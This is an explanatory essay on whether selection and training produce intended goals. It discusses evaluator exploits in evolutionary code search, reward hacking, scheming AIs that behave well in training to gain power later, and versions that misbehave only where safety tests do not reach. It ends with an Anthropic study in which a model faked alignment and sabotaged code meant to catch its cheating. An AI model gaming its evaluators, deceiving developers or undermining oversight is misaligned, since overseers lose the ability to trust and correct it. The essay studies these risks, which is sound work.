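For comparison, the best of eight fresh attempts by the model beat only 22.1% of the human warriors collectively. Some of evolution's advantage may come from having 1,000 tries instead of eight.

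The researchers then changed the opponents. In each round, the search evolved a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. They ran this from 96 starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that had not been used in selection. Over the rounds, the winners beat or tied with a growing share of these human-written warriors. One of the better winners beat 80% of them.

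This kind of competition can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When each new warrior had to face as many as ten previous winners instead of only the latest one, the number of cycles fell by 77%.

Over the rounds, the 96 runs became more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed about as different as before. The convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by a warrior's scores against each human opponent, and code by a list of numbers that a language model calculated from the program's text.

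Part of this similarity may also come from how behaviour was measured. If all the warriors get better at beating the same opponents, their lists of scores will tend to become more similar, even if they win in different ways. The result fits the premise that many different systems score well, and it resembles laboratory evolution, where separate populations often become alike in fitness but less alike genetically.

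### How often exploits succeed

A language model that takes a program's purpose into account may write far fewer exploits than blind mutation would, but a single exploit can still redirect the search. If one proposal in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every program that does the intended task, a search that makes 2,000 proposals has an 86% chance of finding at least one. Selection will favour that exploit as a parent from then on.

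The token-cost comparison gives some of the best measurements from 2026. Three of its five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run of a scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as the exploit. In three runs, every program in the upper part of the archive was an exploit, so the researchers excluded those runs from their results.

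Another task was to plan cheap routes for sending data through a network. The evaluator calculated costs from network data that the program itself submitted, so a program could make its plan look far cheaper than it was. Running the evaluator again gave the same false cost. The researchers could detect the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

These figures come from five tasks and include a worst case, so they don't give a general exploit rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a rate of 13.9% for the model R1-Zero, but it tested single agents without an evolutionary search.

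Sometimes the model breaks a rule it was never told about. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), evolved programs decided which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The evaluator did not check that they kept exactly the permitted amount. Markers showed which part of the code the model could change, but the search software did not enforce them and its standard prompt did not mention them. The search exploited these gaps twice. After the first time, the researchers made the evaluator check the amount, and after the second they went back to an earlier program.

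*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a more general defence. A second AI agent reads the code of each program that passes and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags cannot become parents. This could catch exploits that nobody anticipated, but the search may find programs that fool the second agent, just as programs in Avida evolved to pass Ofria's test.

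### When the check covers the whole aim

When a computer checks a proof, passing the check can be all that the designers want. In one of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve found a general way to build small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that the method works and derived a formula for the size of the sets. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs.

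If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated is true, however strange the proof looks. Many different proofs could pass, and any of them would do. The counting argument fails here because its third premise, that few high scorers are what the designers wanted, is false. However, the formal statement may not express what the mathematicians meant, and they may also want a proof that helps them understand the result.

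Some engineering tasks come close to this. Before Google added an arithmetic circuit from AlphaEvolve to a chip design, the circuit had to pass verification that it still computed the correct results. The CUDA kernels only had to pass a comparison of outputs on test inputs, and a flaw in the check let kernels pass without computing those outputs themselves. The gap between the test and the intended use is wider for a coding agent, because a benchmark covers a small sample of the work people will give the agent.

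*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that these searches work only in fields that have evaluators. Even in mathematics, people have to write a suitable evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

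## Does the argument carry over to trained AI?

Developers usually train AI models by gradient descent rather than evolutionary search. A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the prediction error, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

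If two networks would give the same answers throughout training, the score cannot separate them, just as selection could not separate the two ball-fetching robots. The first premise of the counting argument, that selection responds only to the score, therefore carries over. But gradient descent adjusts a single network in small, calculated steps, so the final network depends heavily on the training data and the starting point. The likelihood of an intended outcome still depends on how easily training reaches it as well as on how many alternatives exist.

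### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for pessimism in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains the biological part of their argument.

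The argument begins with why squirrels hide nuts. Their ancestors had to survive winters long before they had brains that could plan to store food in order to survive and reproduce, and evolution could produce an urge to hide nuts much more easily than such a brain. The urge works, though not especially well. In a small number of studies, squirrels left more than 70% of the nuts they had hidden unrecovered.

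Yudkowsky and Soares explain the human taste for sugar in the same way. Genes could link a sweet taste to the brain's existing reward system far more easily than supply a concept of nutrition. Sweetness was correlated with nutrition in our ancestors' environment, but modern technology has separated the two, and the tastiest foods are now bad for us.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to strengthen whatever most easily improves a model's behaviour at the time, even if this builds in drives that nobody intended. Their main current example is flattery. Training often rewarded language models for pleasing users, and the training examples fitted both "help the user" and "make the user say this was helpful". Yudkowsky and Soares think the models acquired something like an impulse to flatter, which can seriously harm users at risk of psychosis. They predict that a superintelligence would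 have many such drives and far more ways to satisfy them, most of which would leave no room for humans.

This is more than a counting argument. In their account, squirrels evolved an instinct because it was easier to reach than a plan, not because there are more possible instincts than plans. But the comparison is weaker for language models. Unlike the squirrel, they already have the desired concept, because they learn what people mean by "helpful" from human writing before developers start to reward helpfulness. The flattery shows that training may still not use that concept.

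The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. This is a reasonable objection to the book's predictions about superintelligence, but researchers can measure flattery in existing models and test whether different training removes it.

### Whether humans missed evolution's target

The comparison with humans seems to assume that evolution had a target. One objection is that reproductive fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

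Suppose a breeder wants pale moths, and 60% of the moths' colour genes are the pale version. The breeder lets all 36 pale moths reproduce, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If these moths contribute equally, the pale version makes up 67.5% of the next generation's colour genes. On average, each pale gene leaves about 1.4 times as many copies as each dark one, so it has the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour. In the wild, birds can have the same effect by eating the moths they see most easily. If soot then blackens the trees, the same birds will eat more of the pale moths, and dark moths will survive more often.

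On this view, evolution selected for a mixture of traits that people still have, including desires to have sex, have children and look after them. People also limited family size before contraception. Several foraging societies practised infanticide because parents who moved constantly could not carry more than one small child. The lesson for AI would then be fairly hopeful, because training a model to care about people is more like selecting for parental care, which has lasted, than like selecting for an abstract quantity that no animal could represent.

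Defenders of the comparison reply that it needs only a drive that led to reproduction in one environment and leads somewhere else in another, not a single, fixed target. With some drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, the brain has to work out what to do, so behaviour can change suddenly when new actions become possible. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but once it became possible, people with the same drives eradicated smallpox. Similarly, an AI could have an odd goal from the start and behave helpfully for as long as that was the best way to achieve it.

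Many critics accept this much but reject the stronger claim that an AI's later behaviour will be unrecognisable to the people who trained it. The evidence from human history is mixed, because birth rates have fallen a long way but most people still want children and put great effort into raising them.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, two writers disagree about whether humanity as a whole counts as a success. One points out that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. The other replies that people want technology for other reasons and that population growth was a side effect. Individuals also pass up easy chances to spread their genes. For example, few men are keen to donate sperm.

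The second writer ends by doubting that evolution has any goals. This is the best answer to the dispute, and it limits what human history can show. That history can show that drives diverge from the criterion that produced them, but not that an outcome fell short of what a designer intended, because nobody intended anything for humans. The first writer also concedes that humanity's success depended on a large population in which individual differences averaged out, so it offers less reassurance if a single AI could take over.

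The economist Robin Hanson raises a different problem in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, arguing that if we can infer almost nothing about what a mind will want later from its past training or selection, the same should apply to our descendants, whom culture and selection will also change. A commenter on the essay compares undirected change to random edits to an engine's blueprint. Most such edits would ruin the engine, although a knowledgeable engineer could change it safely. The commenter in effect concedes that change alone is not the problem, because the outcome depends on how well the people directing it understand what they are changing.

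### Learning within a lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that we can't learn anything about AI training from human evolution because the two differ too much. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up, as supposedly happened with humans.

Evolution changes a lineage's genes once per generation. If a brain updates itself just twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years. Genes can build the brain and its reward system, but they cannot intervene when someone learns a habit that reduces fitness. AI developers, by contrast, apply their training signal directly to the system whose behaviour they care about.

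Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system meeting new conditions. Each person's brain learns from birth in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two models trained separately on different data than one model trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Differences in their behavior therefore do not show how a single trained model will behave when its circumstances change.

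He explains the sudden growth of human abilities in a similar way. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Culture lets people pass some of it on. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to prevent. To recreate the human case, they would have to build a learner inside their training system, give it about a billion times as many updates as the outer process, and never check what it learned.

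Pope's argument is convincing about contraception, since people learn about it during their lives. It is less convincing about sugar, because babies like sweet tastes from birth. Evolution built in that preference as a proxy, and it stopped serving its old function when the food supply changed.

Critics have answered that future AI systems will become more powerful and receive very different training data at the same time. Pope agrees that data largely determine a model's values, and he thinks rapid progress is riskier if it comes from AI systems refining their own training data than if it comes from AI systems improving algorithms. He still expects the risks to be manageable. His supporters add that more capable models have usually been easier to train to behave well. However, the evidence would look much the same if a capable model behaved well only because it had worked out that developers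 would otherwise change it.

Direct training removes one obstacle that evolution faced, but it still acts only on the behaviour that developers score. Pope therefore weakens the biological evidence that trained systems will acquire unwanted drives, but does not show that they will acquire the drives their developers intend.

### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky made a separate argument in a 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. Gyges quotes its central passage, which is about all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that all these minds share some property has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has the property has as many chances to be true.

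This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every intelligent machine must be kind or must want what humans want. But like a universality proof, it concerns what exists and not what a search will find, so it is a limited guide to what developers will build. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim about likelihood in their book, where they call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Gyges argues that such confidence makes sense only if training resembles a random draw from a vast space.

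The argument does not carry over to trained AI. A network with random weights produces noise. Developers reach useful systems by starting from earlier designs and training on data that comes overwhelmingly from humans, so the resulting systems probably contain a great deal of information about human concerns. Gyges concludes that we should study the paths from existing systems instead of counting all possible minds. Gyges does not conclude that AI is safe, since human writing also describes cruelty and bad ideas, and careless developers could still cause a disaster.

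*counting arguments in ai safety* adds that even the phrase "a random goal" has no clear meaning. It illustrates this with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, its corners touching the edge, and then draw a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how you choose the line:

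- If you pick two random points on the edge and join them, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line, the chance is 1/4.

Goals, like these lines, have no natural unit of measurement. We could count the sentences that describe goals, the programs that pursue them or the network weights that produce them, and get different proportions.

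A commenter replies that friendly goals will be a tiny fraction on almost any measure, unless someone builds a lot of specific information into the measure. The essay's author answers that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but clever animals often have legs because selection made them useful. Training is also meant to supply specific information, and training data put an enormous amount of it into a model. The remaining question is whether this includes the information that separates the intended goal from its close imitations.

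### Counting schemers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more careful counting argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer here is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later and pursue some other goal. Belrose and Pope distinguish two versions of his argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024).

In the strict version of the argument, a model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to seek high reward during training. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore earn high reward, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. In the hazy version, the claim is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have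 a reason to rule it out. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version but admits that it is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would have predicted the failure of modern machine learning. Suppose a network trains on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. More than 10<sup>430,000,000</sup> different functions give the right answer on all 992 examples, and nearly all of them are wrong almost everywhere else. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, no network would learn to add. In practice, networks do learn to add pairs they have not seen.

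Networks can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training examples but fail on others. These networks scored almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training on the same problem produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples. As with the self-assembling tiles, some outcomes were far easier to reach than others with the same score, but here the easier outcomes were the ones the designers wanted.

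Carlsmith replied with an analogy in a comment below the essay. Suppose all you know about Bob is that he ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. You could sensibly guess that he ate at a Chinese one. You then learn that he recently went golfing, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting failed to predict his choice of leisure, but that is very little evidence about what he likes to eat. Similarly, the success of networks on new examples shows that training favours solutions that generalise, but perhaps not which goals it favours.

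The two cases also differ in that the new sums were the same kind of problem as the old ones. A robot that heads for anything red would also pass any number of new tests with red balls. Passing such tests is evidence that a model doesn't fail arbitrarily, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on a proxy.

Langosco and colleagues produced a proxy of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin, the network still played skilfully but often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and running to the end had scored equally well in training, as the counting argument requires. A little steering, by moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels, made the network much less likely to run past it.

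Belrose and Pope also question whether a goal is something separate from behaviour. They discuss an old puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor used to attack the theory of natural selection. The puzzle is how selection could favour a frog that snaps at flies over one that snaps at small black dots, when both catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no precise inner goal for selection to get right, and that evolution and AI training need only produce systems that behave properly in every situation they are likely to meet.

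That standard is sensible but demanding. A frog in a laboratory full of black pellets would go hungry however we described its goals. If developers cannot test every situation an AI will meet, the difficulty remains even if we describe it only in terms of behaviour.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, agrees that the strict argument is very weak but thinks they are overconfident, because developers might accidentally reward deception. Carlsmith also points to two arguments based on the path training takes. In one, a model picks up a proxy goal before it understands that it is in training, and later behaves well to protect that goal. In the other, training adjusts a half-trained model towards the nearest goal that earns full reward, and that goal happens to make it a schemer. Neither argument depends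 mainly on counting, so the objections to counting are not enough to refute them.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because AI developers have a plan and natural selection did not. He thinks that if someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely become friendly and correctable, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest of them carefully continued the programme, he thinks it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of humans today.

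The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar objection in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He lists several things that developers can do and evolution could not:

- They can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones they have designed to provoke bad behaviour.
- They can shape an individual mind throughout training, instead of choosing among random variants.
- They can partly inspect what happens inside it.
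- They can train against a general desire for power, which evolution often rewarded.

Muir's hens support this view, because he selected for the right thing, the productivity of whole cages, and got almost exactly what he wanted. The tame foxes are more ambiguous evidence, because researchers dispute which of their other traits came from selection for tameness.

One defender of the book replies that MacAskill has left out most of its argument. By this account, the comparison with evolution is meant to show only that training and the resulting preferences are related in complicated ways. The book then adds that some of the complications are hard to notice and correct, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built other AIs, so better tests early in training would not reveal them.

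Another defender uses the colour of tigers to show how selection can miss something important. Deer and antelope are poor at distinguishing orange from green, so tigers evolved to be hard for their prey to see while remaining bright orange to human eyes. Tests of an AI might similarly miss something important. A critic answers that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which no dog breeder can do, and that trained networks tend towards simple solutions. The difficulty would then be choosing the right examples, which is more manageable than an outcome that could be almost anything.

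The breeding comparison is least reliable when an AI moves into conditions that nobody could test. A farmer who breeds calm cows keeps them on the same kind of farm. An AI may gain the ability to escape human control, and developers cannot easily test beforehand how it would behave then. An AI given a little power at a time has reason to wait for more, and it may not treat a staged opportunity as real. Inspecting the model could help, but only as far as developers understand what they find.

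Breeding is still the better comparison for judging whether steering works, because breeders have a goal and repeatedly correct toward it. It suggests that developers can often get a trait they can measure, and that they will need to measure anything else they care about.

### Selection that nobody planned

A separate worry is that AI systems may evolve by natural selection while people are using them. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich examine a 2023 argument for this by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. He argues that AI systems in a competitive market meet the three conditions for natural selection, because they differ, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expects these systems to become selfish and hungry for power, because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.

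Boudry and Friederich accept that the three conditions hold, but reply that a process can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree. In typical natural selection, organisms inherit small, undirected changes from one or two parents. AI developers borrow ideas from many rival systems, redesign large parts at once and have some idea of what a change will do. They also choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare the process to domestication, in which fierce competition to be chosen can favour docile animals. They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection could favour those that resist being switched off.

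Domestication protects people only against traits the breeders can detect. Suppose a company has 1,000 versions of an AI model. Of these, 900 behave well everywhere, 90 misbehave openly, and 10 misbehave only in situations the company's safety test does not cover. The test removes the 90 but leaves the 10, which are now about 1.1% of the remaining versions, and repeating the same test would not remove them.

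Now suppose the hidden misbehaviour makes a version slightly more successful, perhaps because it takes shortcuts on users' tasks, so that this version leaves 5% more copies in each round than the others. After 50 rounds, its share has risen to about 11%, although every version has passed every test. Ofria's digital organisms evolved in a similar way, copying themselves slowly in the test environment and quickly elsewhere. This can happen without any model intending to deceive anyone. The company could stop it by measuring behaviour in actual use, as Ofria eventually did.

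### Evidence from trained models

Experiments on language models can test parts of the argument directly. The AI company Anthropic reported one such experiment in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as making a program appear to pass its tests without solving the task. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked.

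The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code meant to detect cheating. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour there, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

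The cheating shows that some high scorers are not what the designers wanted, which is the weakest form of the third premise. The researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where they would work, so the experiment does not show how often a model would cheat without this help. The rest of the results do not fit well with treating training as a random draw. The model's other behaviour changed in related ways, as if it had learned to be the kind of system that cheats, and one change to the instructions altered what it learned from the same rewards. Breeding also produces correlated side effects, and in this experiment the researchers found a way to prevent most of them.
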